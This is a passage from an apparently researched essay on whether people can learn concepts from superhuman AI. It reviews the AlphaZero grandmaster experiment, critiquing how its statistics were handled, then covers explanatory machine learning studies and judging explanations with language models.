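Jiao and colleagues used no labels in training, but they had definitions of 172 human chess concepts and used labelled concepts to decide which features to strengthen. Their results show that an unlabelled search can find directions that influence play, and that people can identify some of them afterwards. The results don't show whether any of the remaining features are foreign, and Maia-2 is an unlikely place to find foreign concepts because it learned to imitate people.

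Running the same procedure on a self-taught engine would be more informative. Researchers could set aside every feature that known concepts predict well, strengthen each of the others in turn, and keep those that reliably improve the engine's moves. An autoencoder with thousands of features would leave a long list to check, and some of the features kept would be human concepts that nobody had thought to include among the known ones.

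Maia-2 could help shorten that list. Its activations contain what a network needs to predict human moves. They aren't a record of human thought either, but they are closer to human knowledge than AlphaZero's representation of human games is. If a simple formula can predict a feature's strength from Maia-2's activations, people may well have the concept already. If not, the feature would be a better candidate for a foreign concept than one that is only more common in a machine's games.

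## Did grandmasters learn AlphaZero's concepts?

A vector that passes both filters represents a concept that another AlphaZero network can learn and that seems more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn 13 such concepts. They recruited four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, all with current or former world championship titles, because they suspected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn something beyond it. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a 2024 post on the chess site Lichess, names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous.

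Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had a concept in common. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and some of the lines from its search. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned the puzzles to the first and third phases and asked the players to write down their thinking in every phase.

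Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on a theme, but a pupil usually knows that the puzzles belong together. The grandmasters saw 12 or 16 positions without names or labels, so they didn't know which four illustrated the same concept and had to work out any common idea themselves. Schut and colleagues left out written explanations because a bad explanation could have spoiled the lesson.

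### The scores

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +11 |

All four improved, but nearly half of the total gain came from the first grandmaster. The other three went from 33% to 49%. The last player's result is slightly inconsistent. The article reports a rise of 6 percentage points, which is right for 7 out of 16, but 7 out of 15 would be a rise of 9.

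Before studying, only the first grandmaster scored below the 20% limit that the student networks had to meet overall. The other three found between 25% and 38% of AlphaZero's moves, so they may already have known some of the concepts or found the moves for other reasons.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85. The standard error, which estimates how much that average would vary by chance from one experiment to the next, looks too small.

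We can check it from the published counts. The change for each concept is a whole number of puzzles. The two concepts that got worse lost at least one puzzle each, so the eight that improved must have gained at least 13 between them to reach a total of 11. The standard error is smallest when the changes are as even as possible, which means five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. Then

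sum of squared changes = 5 × 2² + 3 × 1² + 2 × (−1)² = 25
variance = (25 − 11²/13) / 12 ≈ 1.31
standard error = √(1.31/13) ≈ 0.32

Every other set of changes that fits the counts gives a larger figure, so the standard error by the usual formula is at least 0.32. Schut and colleagues don't explain in the main article how they calculated theirs. They may have left out the last square root, because 1.31/13 is about 0.10, and a slightly less even set of changes would give about 0.12. This is only a guess, which outsiders can't check because the players' individual answers are private.

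The average gain of 0.85 is about seven times the published standard error, which would leave almost no doubt that scores rose. But it is at most 2.7 times the corrected standard error. At that ratio, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 2% of the time if the lessons had no effect and the concepts were independent of each other. The published counts, including each player's total, also fit another set of changes: two gains of 3, two of 2, four of 1, one loss of 1 and one loss of 2. With those changes, the standard error is 0.41 and the probability is about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

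A player's scores on different concepts aren't independent either. If a grandmaster was tired or unsure of the format in the first phase, all of that player's scores would tend to rise together later. The simplest check is whether all four players improved. They did, which would happen one time in 16 if each was equally likely to get better or worse.

The grandmasters probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in puzzles like these, but we know little about how much better. Even with the smallest possible standard error, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.5 extra puzzles out of four. Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and as a "preliminary human study" on their research group's website. They ask for a larger experiment.

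### Two puzzles for one concept

Schut and colleagues describe one concept in detail, using two puzzles from the first phase. The grandmaster who worked on it missed both.

In the first puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead played it to g5, written 9.Bg5 because it is White's ninth move.

In AlphaZero's main line, Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

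Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a bishop's line of attack on the queen. White could save the queen but takes the knight instead. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, which are worth 7 in total. White doesn't win anything back straight away and continues developing pieces.

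According to Schut and colleagues, White is better at the end of this line because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. With the pawn still on h7, White would be lost. This may be partly because White's capture on g4 moves a pawn off the h-column, so a rook there could attack the pawn on h6.

In the second puzzle, White's king stands on b1 with a pawn in front of it. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later in one of its lines, it pushes that pawn to b4, where Black's queen can take it with check. The king moves into the corner, and White brings the queen to b2 and a rook to a3. By move 32, White has given up three pawns and a knight but still has the better position.

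The grandmaster understood the point of the queen move after seeing the solution. It stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects the pawn on f4 and puts the queen on a better square in case White later plays b4. But the grandmaster called the plan of pushing that pawn "not natural". A player who learned to keep the pawns in front of the king on their starting squares would be unlikely to consider it.

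Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical ideas against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term or preventive goals, often by improving a piece's placement. In both puzzles, White makes a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice. The researchers admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common, or why AlphaZero would treat the ideas in them as a single concept.

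Their description is accurate, but a player couldn't do much with it because it applies equally well to the queen sacrifice with the pawn on h7, which loses. To have the concept, a player would need to tell these two cases apart. The vector may separate them, since its thousands of numbers can hold more detail than a one-sentence description.

The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4, which Schut and colleagues cite as evidence that people can learn it. A single rise of this size is weak evidence. A player who learned nothing and had a steady 25% chance of solving each puzzle would get none of the first four and at least two of the next four about 8% of the time. At that rate, we'd expect about one such rise by luck among 13 concepts.

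The players' comments are more useful for judging novelty. They called some ideas "something new" and others "very complicated", and one wrote of a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". AlphaZero's concepts are being compared with what these experts know, so their surprise is more direct evidence than a score calculated from AlphaZero's activations. But a grandmaster can find a move new and still recognise every idea behind it. Schut and colleagues say that the elements of this concept are known from other contexts, and that the novelty lies in combining them in these positions.

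### Did they learn to expect strange moves?

The grandmasters could have improved without learning any of the 13 concepts. After studying a dozen solutions in which the obvious move was wrong, a player might become more willing to choose a strange one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, which psychologists call priming. Suppose that in every puzzle a grandmaster is choosing between a natural move and a strange one, and AlphaZero always plays the strange one. A grandmaster who picked the strange move 25% of the time before the lesson and 47% afterwards would match the pooled results exactly.

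Schut and colleagues reply that elite players routinely search for non-obvious ideas, so they are probably harder to prime than weaker players. That is reasonable, though they accept that the size of the effect is unclear. The first-phase scores also weaken the reply, because these players missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves despite this habit, which left plenty of room for a general change in attitude to raise their scores.

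The lack of labels makes priming more of a worry. A player had to notice which four positions belonged together and what they shared to learn a particular concept, but could use all 12 or 16 to learn about AlphaZero's general style, such as that it gives less weight to material than people do or readily switches from one side of the board to the other. Learning this style from AlphaZero is worthwhile, but it is different from learning a particular concept. If the Lichess post has the names right, Kramnik had less of the style to discover, because he had already co-written the earlier study of human concepts in AlphaZero.

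Schut and colleagues could have measured the effect of such general lessons with a control group, but they used a control only for the student networks. Some grandmasters could have studied solved AlphaZero positions unrelated to the test concepts. If they had improved just as much, the choice of prototypes wouldn't have mattered. The network that studied prototypes also improved on random positions, so part of the grandmasters' gain may well have been general too.

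### Puzzle difficulty and scoring

The puzzles in the third phase may have been easier. Schut and colleagues list variation in difficulty as a possible confounder. With only four puzzles in each test, this variation can have a large effect on the score for a single concept. If a concept has four puzzles that the player always solves and four that the player never solves, there are 70 ways to divide them into two tests of four. In 17 of these, the second test has at least three of the easy puzzles, and the score rises by two or more without any learning.

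Over many concepts, though, a random split should make the first test easier as often as it makes the second easier. These differences in difficulty also make the changes between tests vary more, so a correctly calculated standard error already accounts for them. They are therefore a good reason not to conclude much from any one concept, but a weaker explanation for the overall rise.

Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero is also a problem because some positions have two good moves, and a player who finds the one AlphaZero doesn't choose gets no credit. Even separate training runs of AlphaZero favored different replies in the Ruy Lopez opening, so these puzzles may partly measure how closely a player matches one program's arbitrary choices. Schut and colleagues also point out that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while people play to beat a particular opponent who may be weaker, tired or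 short of time. A grandmaster who rejects a queen sacrifice because it would be hard to follow up in a real game may be making a sensible choice.

A player can also choose AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason, for instance playing the bishop to g5 because it looks aggressive, without seeing that the pawn on h6 matters. Independent experts could have detected this by grading the players' written notes without knowing which phase they came from, but the published results count only moves.

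### Concepts or calculation?

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the players learned much about concepts. It argues that people often notice a familiar idea in a position but don't play it because they miss a critical move later in the line. Weighing several ideas can also be harder than finding them. On this view, the grandmasters failed in the first phase mainly because AlphaZero calculates better.

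The bishop puzzle fits this argument. All strong players know about provoking a pawn move near the enemy king. To see that it is worth doing here, they must look five moves ahead, consider giving up the queen, and judge correctly who is winning, which depends on whether a pawn has moved one square. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* adds a second reason for the move. After 9.Be3, Black can get a good position by exchanging knights, moving the other knight to h5 and advancing the f-pawn, but that advance is less effective once Black has played h6. A player could find this reason with ordinary knowledge and some careful calculation.

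The difficulty of calculation explains the low scores before the lesson better than it explains the rise afterward. Studying a dozen solutions is unlikely to improve a grandmaster's calculation much, but it could teach which lines are worth calculating, for example a queen sacrifice when the enemy king has lost its pawn cover. Schut and colleagues similarly think that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero developed its own links between ideas and positions.

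The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, the players knew the individual ideas, and the disagreement is over whether knowing when to use them amounts to a new concept. It does under the broad definition that Schut and colleagues use, which includes new combinations. Even if the grandmasters learned everything they were supposed to, they would have learned new uses for familiar ideas. The experiment couldn't show whether people can learn a concept built on many layers of definition that no human has, like the 20 layers described earlier.

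To separate concepts from calculation, researchers could show grandmasters the position at the end of the queen sacrifice, once with the pawn on h6 and once with it on h7, and ask who is better. If the grandmasters judged both correctly before any teaching, they already had the necessary understanding and only failed to see that far ahead. If they misjudged the h6 position and then learned to judge it and similar positions correctly, they would have learned something about chess that calculation had not given them.

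### A better experiment

An experiment could separate concept learning from priming by having each grandmaster study AlphaZero's prototypes for three concepts and then testing them on those three and three others. Priming should raise scores on all six, while learning a concept should raise the score only on that concept. Other players would study the other three, so that a difference in difficulty between the two sets wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

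To give every player the same amount of practice, the lessons would also include solved AlphaZero positions unrelated to the six concepts. These should be as difficult and surprising as the prototypes, and could be chosen by running a random vector through the same selection procedure. Their solutions would serve as a placebo, similar to the one in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which taught forks and pins, two basic chess tactics. Every learner in that study received good move recommendations, but one group got no explanation, one got a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no useful reason, and one got an explanation they could act on.

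The test should also contain positions where the natural move is best and the strange one is a mistake. In the simple model of priming above, a player who picks the strange move 47% of the time instead of 25% would see their score on these positions fall from 75% to 53%, while a player who had learned when the strange move works would not. The two versions of the queen sacrifice would make a good pair, because they look almost identical but have opposite answers.

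A second test a month later, again with new positions, would show whether the improvement lasted. The published experiment ended with the third phase, and a general readiness to consider odd moves might fade within days. Researchers could also use several strong engines to measure how much each answer weakens the player's position, so that a good move would get full credit even if it differed from AlphaZero's.

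The lessons could also be better. The grandmasters had a fixed time, and Schut and colleagues think unlimited time might lead to deeper insight. They would also like players to try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, so that a player who preferred the bishop on e3 could find out what was wrong with it. Better lessons might help show whether the five concepts on which nobody improved were impossible to learn or just badly taught.

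Lomasov and colleagues note that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess positions. If the grandmasters also recognised a concept in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, they would be less likely to be relying on familiar arrangements of pieces. They could fail this hard test and still have learned something, since a concept may be useful only in standard chess.

Much of this is feasible. The puzzles from the human experiment are public, so other researchers can give them to new players without access to AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues would have to supply the unrelated positions, or researchers could run the whole procedure on an open program such as Leela Chess Zero.

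The number of players needed depends on how much of the gain was specific to the concepts. If all of it was, players would score 47% on studied concepts and 25% on the others. About 70 puzzles of each kind, or six players solving 12 of each, would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If half of the gain came from priming, the scores would be 47% and 36%, and the same test would need about 310 puzzles of each kind, or 26 players. It would probably need somewhat more because results on puzzles for the same concept tend to be correlated. It would not be difficult to recruit 26 grandmasters, though it would be if they all had to be world champions.

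## When does explaining a machine's strategy help people, and when does it harm them?

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves without any written explanation, so we can't tell from their scores whether an explanation would have helped. To find out, researchers need to have two groups study the same examples and give only one group an explanation. Donald Michie built this comparison into a definition of machine learning he published in 1988.

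Michie distinguished three grades of machine learner. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also puts what it has learned into symbols, such as written rules. An ultra-strong learner must also teach people those rules well enough that they do better than people who studied only the data. AlphaZero is a weak learner by this standard, however well it plays. A program that prints 4,000 accurate rules is a strong learner, but it isn't ultra-strong unless somebody performs better after reading them.

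### A family tree disguised as chemistry

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues first demonstrated the third grade 30 years later, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). Their program, Metagol, works out logical rules from examples and background facts. They gave 22 cognitive science students the same material as Metagol, which was some facts and test results from an invented branch of chemistry, and asked them to work out what "exothermic" meant there. The facts were really a family tree with new names for "father" and "mother", and "exothermic" stood for "grandparent". Metagol's answer had four rules, one for each combination of mother and father.

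Thirteen of the students attempted a rule, and one got it right. The students answered seven questions about the concept, then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. Another 21 students saw the rules without trying to work them out first.

| Students | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Searched for the rule, before seeing it | 1.76 |
| The same students, after seeing it | 5.24 |
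| Saw the rule at once | 4.33 |

The first two averages leave out the student who found the rule. Including that student's perfect score would raise the first average to 2.00. The fairest comparison is between 1.76 and 4.33, because neither group had practised on the questions. The gap is 2.6 points with a standard error of about 0.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Still, 1.76 is oddly low, because five of the seven questions asked whether a relation was true, and students who guessed on those would average 2.5. Many probably answered "don't know", in which case part of the gain came from students becoming more willing to answer. The test may also have measured how well students follow a rule in front of them. Muggleton and colleagues define comprehension as accuracy "without further sight" of the rules, but they don't report taking the rules away.

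The students had also studied Prolog, the language the rules were written in, and they all knew what a grandparent is. So the experiment showed that people can use a short rule they couldn't find themselves, but it didn't involve a concept that was new to them.

A companion experiment with 78 students tested what makes such rules hard. One rule defined an ancestor as a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. It is short, but a reader has to apply it again for every generation. Only 32 students recognised the concept, and the 39 who misnamed it scored an average of 3.08 out of 7. For "grandparent", even students who misnamed the concept averaged 5.04.

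The experiment also tested whether an intermediate concept helps. Adding "parent" to the definitions cuts "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three. The addition raised scores only in the hardest condition, where the relations had meaningless names and students answered the questions before trying to name the concept. Even there, the result could be chance (p = 0.09). Students who know about mothers and fathers may supply "parent" for themselves, which they couldn't do with a foreign concept.

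### Noughts and crosses on three islands

Explanations can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. They first tried ordinary noughts and crosses, but most adults already played it well, and explanations had no consistent effect. They then used another disguised version, the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each, and one or more resources in each territory. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories that share a resource.

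Two programs, MIGO and MIPlain, learned to win. MIGO could only make legal moves and recognise a won board. MIPlain could also count pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty.

| Position | MIGO's rule, without pairs | MIPlain's rule, with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one | Complete a line | Complete a line |
| Win in two | Move so that the opponent can't win next turn, but you can after any reply | Move so that you have exactly two pairs and the opponent has none |
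| Win in three | Move so that the opponent can't win within two turns, but you can after any reply | Make exactly one pair, such that you can win in two once the opponent has blocked it |

The number square shows how much work the extra concept saves:

    8  1  6
    3  5  7
    4  9  2

Suppose a player holds 4 and 6, the opponent holds 5 and 8, and it is the player's turn. Taking 2 guarantees a win in two moves. With MIPlain's rule, the player only needs to see that 2 and 6 form a pair because 7 is free, that 2 and 4 form a pair because 9 is free, and that the opponent has no pairs. With MIGO's rule, the player has to check each of the opponent's four replies and up to three of the player's own moves after each, for a total of up to 16 positions.

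### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only inside a cognitive window with two limits. The first is on the number of possible strategies that a learner has to search through. They assume that learners build a strategy from m templates and p basic terms, with at most j conditions in each rule. The number of possible strategies with n rules is then

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

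For MIPlain, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so this comes to 32ⁿ. Each additional rule makes the search 32 times larger. Two rules give 1,024 possible strategies, and four give about a million. MIPlain's strategy for winning in three has seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. If there are more possible strategies than a group can search, Ai and colleagues predict that the explanation will do harm.

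The second limit concerns how much work it takes to apply the strategy. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols a person would have to keep in mind at each step. They compare the total with that of a strategy built from as few basic terms as possible, which here is MIGO's. If the explained strategy takes just as much work, they predict no benefit. MIPlain and MIGO have the same rule for winning in one move, so explaining that rule shouldn't help. MIPlain's other two rules take less work than MIGO's.

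This calculation treats counting pairs as a single step. That was reasonable in the experiment, because the screen bolded two matching resources or two cells on the same island. Without the bolding, a beginner might have had to check every island and resource, and the rule would have saved much less work.

### Where the explanation did harm

Ninety people took part online. Everyone learned what a pair is, chose moves in 15 positions (five of each kind), studied nine training examples, and then tried rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. Both groups saw which training moves were right. One group also got words and pictures, generated from MIPlain's rules, explaining why the right move worked and where the wrong one failed. Nobody saw MIGO's rules, so the comparison between the two programs is purely theoretical. The main analysis covered 58 people with middling first scores, 29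 in each group.

When a win took one move, the explanations made no difference. When it took two, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028). When it took three, the groups started at the same level, but performance fell in the group with explanations (p = 0.005), which Ai and colleagues count as significantly worse than unaided study. They give the average scores only in a chart, so the size of these effects is hard to judge.

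The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Testing three kinds of position gave three chances of a result due to chance, so the standard correction multiplies each p-value by three. This gives 0.084 for the benefit and 0.015 for the harm, and only the value for harm is below the usual 5% threshold.

Ai and colleagues think the harm came from learning only part of the rule. The number square again shows how this could happen. Suppose the player holds 8, the opponent holds 1, and it is the player's turn. Taking 4 makes a pair, since 3 is free. The opponent must take 3, and the player then takes 5 and has two pairs. Taking 2 also makes a pair, since 5 is free, but the opponent blocks by taking 5 and gets a pair too, with 9 free. The player must then take 9, and the forced win is gone. Someone who remembers only "make one pair" has no reason to prefer 4 to 2.

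The players' own descriptions fit this account. Some players, and a small group of students in Bamberg, described the strategies behind a selection of their moves. None of the 86 descriptions of wins in three met the standard for a good answer.

Ai and colleagues used the same descriptions to estimate that the online group could manage two rules and the students four. The first limit therefore comes partly from the experiment meant to confirm it. A better test would be to fix the limit in advance and predict which explanations do harm in a new game.

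### Merging before sorting

A long strategy might do less harm if people learned its parts first. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of lesson order using two related tasks. In the merging task, participants combined two rows of fruit, each already ordered by weight, into a single ordered row. In the sorting task, they put a jumbled row in order. They couldn't see the weights and had to compare fruits two at a time on a balance.

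Merge sort is an efficient sorting method that starts with single items and keeps merging ordered rows until only one is left. The learning program needed three rules for sorting if it had already learned merging and five if it hadn't. Knowing the new concept gives the learner one more term to choose from but leaves fewer rules to find.

Ai and colleagues analysed 79 people in four groups of 19 or 20. Two groups learned merging first, and the other two learned sorting first. In each pair, one group also saw explanations of merging generated from the program's rules. The groups that learned merging first scored higher on the final sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores in either task.

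Some of the advantage may come from timing. Everyone took the sorting test last, but the merge-first groups took it just after their sorting lessons, while the others had merging lessons and a merging test in between. Adding a group that learned sorting first and then did an unrelated task of the same length would show how much timing matters.

The study also compared people's weighings with those of known sorting methods. Quicksort and merge sort both divide the problem into smaller ones, and these are the shares of attempts that matched either of them:

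| Group | Sorting practice | Sorting test |
|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | 17.5% | 26.3% |
| Merging first, without explanations | 18.7% | 29.4% |
| Sorting first, with explanations | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Sorting first, without explanations | 18.4% | 21.1% |

The share rose more in the merge-first groups. Ai and colleagues conclude that novices rediscovered divide-and-conquer methods, but merge sort made up at most 10% of any group's attempts. With 20 people sorting eight rows each, that is 16 attempts, which two people could have produced. The group that reached 10% had seen no explanations. The order of the lessons seems to have helped people sort better, but there is little evidence that it taught many of them the machine's method.

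### Explanations written by language models

In all these experiments, researchers turned the rules into lessons by hand or with templates made for the task. Language models could do this work much faster. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried them on the problem of finding one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. The best first test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. If p is the smaller share after the split, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

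−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits.

A learning program produced rules for choosing such tests, and language models turned the rules into plain English. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 62 studied these explanations, 42 studied short explanations written by experts, and 40 received none. All got feedback on practice questions and then chose tests in circuits, water pipes with one clog, and ordered lists with one number to find.

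The three groups didn't differ significantly in any of these tasks, even though other language models had rated explanations generated by the same process higher than the handmade templates used in earlier studies.

The short expert explanations may have helped people who started well. Among the 56 people who did best on their first question, those given expert explanations did better on circuits than those who had studied alone (p = 0.046) or with generated explanations (p = 0.038). This is only a lead for future research, because Ai and colleagues tried several such subgroups and the first question seems to have come after the lessons, so the lessons could have affected who counted as a strong starter.

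Ai and colleagues suggest that the generated explanations were too long for the task. The expert explanations covered only the main decision rule. Length and author varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Researchers could repeat the trial with generated explanations as short as the expert ones. The language models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better explanations.

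A chess engine would be harder for a language model to explain. In the circuit study, the models started from rules that already contained the strategy. An engine outputs moves and evaluations, so a language model would have to come up with the reason for a move. That reason could sound convincing and teach a sensible idea but be unrelated to why the engine chose the move.

### Go players after AlphaGo

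The experiments lasted about an hour or less, while professional players can study a machine for years. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for the effects in more than 5.8 million moves by Go professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's alternatives. They report that this took 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 per move.

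Shin and colleagues conclude that superhuman programs "may have improved" human decisions, and that the improvement was associated with more novel moves, meaning moves not found in any earlier recorded game. *AI makes humans better*, a news report reposted on a Go forum, describes 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, as the turning point. It reports that 62% of games included innovative strategies that year, and 88% did in 2018.

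There was no control group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training or competition could have contributed. But a shift in 2016, after more than six decades of records, is hard to explain without the programs. Because the measure of quality is a program's score, players who copy the program automatically score better. But the program is much stronger than any person, so most moves it prefers probably are better.

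It is harder to tell whether players acquired new concepts or copied new moves. A memorised corner sequence that no person had played before counts as novel and improves the player's score, even if the player doesn't know how to respond when an opponent departs from it. In Dharna and colleagues, David Silver recalls that move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line, has become part of Go knowledge and that players now consider it reasonable, but a player can accept such a move without knowing when it is a mistake.

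According to the forum report, players learned some new moves from programs and invented others, which Shin and colleagues also rated highly. Good invented moves are better evidence of understanding than copied ones, because players can't have memorised them from a program. But they could also come from a general willingness to experiment, as the priming explanation suggested for the grandmasters.

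Researchers could separate these possibilities with the same kind of records. They could exclude every sequence of moves that had appeared in published games or analysis by programs, then measure how well professionals played afterwards, when copying should help little. They could also include positions where the kind of move the program usually chooses is a mistake, as in the test suggested for the grandmasters. A chess study could do the same with AlphaZero's strategic sacrifices.

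### What makes a strange concept usable

In the Island Game, the rule for winning in two was short and used pairs, a concept the players had just learned. They could apply it with a glance at the screen, and it came with solved positions. The rule for winning in three also used pairs and came with examples, but it was much longer, and players had to think through the opponent's reply. The ancestor rule was short but took repeated work to apply, and many students misunderstood it. It therefore seems to matter both that a rule is short and uses familiar terms and that it is easy to apply.

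There is less direct evidence that good examples matter, because none of the experiments compared the same explanation with and without them. In the chemistry study, students who worked through examples before seeing the rule scored 5.24, while those who saw the rule immediately scored 4.33, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Ai and colleagues cite older research in which learners often gained nothing from verbal instruction unless they had a problem to apply it to.

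AlphaZero's queen sacrifice has no short definition, and players have no easy way to recognise when it works. A new corner sequence in Go is much easier to use, because a player can memorise it and repeat it in many games. So we'd expect people to adopt a machine's sequences sooner than the reasons behind them.

The controlled experiments all taught disguised versions of human ideas, such as grandparents, forks and dividing a problem in half. None tested a concept built on several layers of unfamiliar concepts. An invented game would allow such a test, because nobody would have concepts for it yet. A program could first teach itself the game. One group of people would then learn the program's concepts in order, each with a name and examples, while a second group got the complete strategy at once and a third got only the examples. If the first group did best, the order and the names would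 have helped. If the second group did worse than the third, explaining the whole strategy at once would have done harm, as it did with wins in three.

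## Can another AI system judge an explanation that people cannot follow?

Most experiments on teaching with explanations needed dozens of people, but a language model can take the same kind of test thousands of times at little cost. It may also share concepts with the system that produced the explanation, as AlphaZero's student network probably did with its teacher. Another model might be the only judge able to follow an explanation that uses a concept foreign to human experts.

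### Predicting with and without the explanation

The usual test measures whether an explanation helps a judge predict what the explained model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, was asked to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. One explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled it. If so, renaming them should remove the error. With the names "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

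To score such an explanation, researchers ask a second model to predict the effect of the change. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) divides the test into two phases. Write x for the original input, y for the first model's answer, x′ for the changed input and e for the explanation. The judge P predicts the answer to x′ twice:

Phase 1: P(x, y, x′)
Phase 2: P(x, y, e, x′)

The score is the gain in accuracy from phase 1 to phase 2 over many changed inputs. A judge that predicts Gemma will repeat its mistake whatever the names are will be wrong in phase 1, and the explanation should correct that prediction in phase 2.

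Chen and colleagues proposed this kind of test in 2023 and called it counterfactual simulatability. Earlier studies asked people to predict a model's answers, which is slow and expensive.

The test also works for activations. The judge reads a description of what some part of a network responds to, predicts how active that part will be on new text, and is scored on how close the predictions are. A natural-language autoencoder turns this into a training method. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from those words. Accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee that a person would interpret the words the same way the second network does.

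### Judges that already know the answer

Phase 1 is essential because a judge can often predict well without an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) had language models predict how a classifier would label short texts, such as the profession it would assign to a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a judge that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Judges that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

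Explanations added little to these scores. For the class "dentist", one method's explanation listed words like "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the label, while another's listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. The judge averaged 0.712 with either method. Three of the four judge models gained slightly from explanations, and the fourth scored lower with them. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the judges' own knowledge helped less.

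Poché and colleagues tested an obvious repair, which is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the judge has to learn what each one means. A deliberately useless explanation, which only linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon", beat every real explanation method, although it contained no information about how the classifier made its decisions.

Both problems would arise in chess. A judge strong enough to share AlphaZero's concepts might find AlphaZero's move without the explanation, which would then add nothing. And an explanation that amounted to "the queen belongs on c1" would let the judge predict the move perfectly in that position without teaching it any concept. Researchers can avoid the first problem by choosing a weaker judge, and the second by testing the judge on positions that the explanation doesn't mention.

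### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour, mainly in language models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. They turned the results into claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They used these experiments, not another model's opinion, to decide which claims were true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

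Some judges saw only the original conversation, while others could also consult a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions, for either of two target models or with judges from any of three model families. The judges used the tools' output, but it misled them about as often as it helped. The output usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour, but not whether one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

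The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which one model had to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into another. So a tool can be good at revealing that a concept is present but poor at explaining what the concept does.

For the main results, language models filtered out behaviour that seemed to have no coherent cause, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a small change in wording. The models might well have classed behaviour driven by a foreign concept as incoherent and removed it too, although Karvonen and colleagues report similar results without the filters.

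Researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. The models got better at this, even on prompts from a different source. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had weaker and more mixed results, so a model may learn to predict its behaviour without learning to explain it equally well.

### The case for new words

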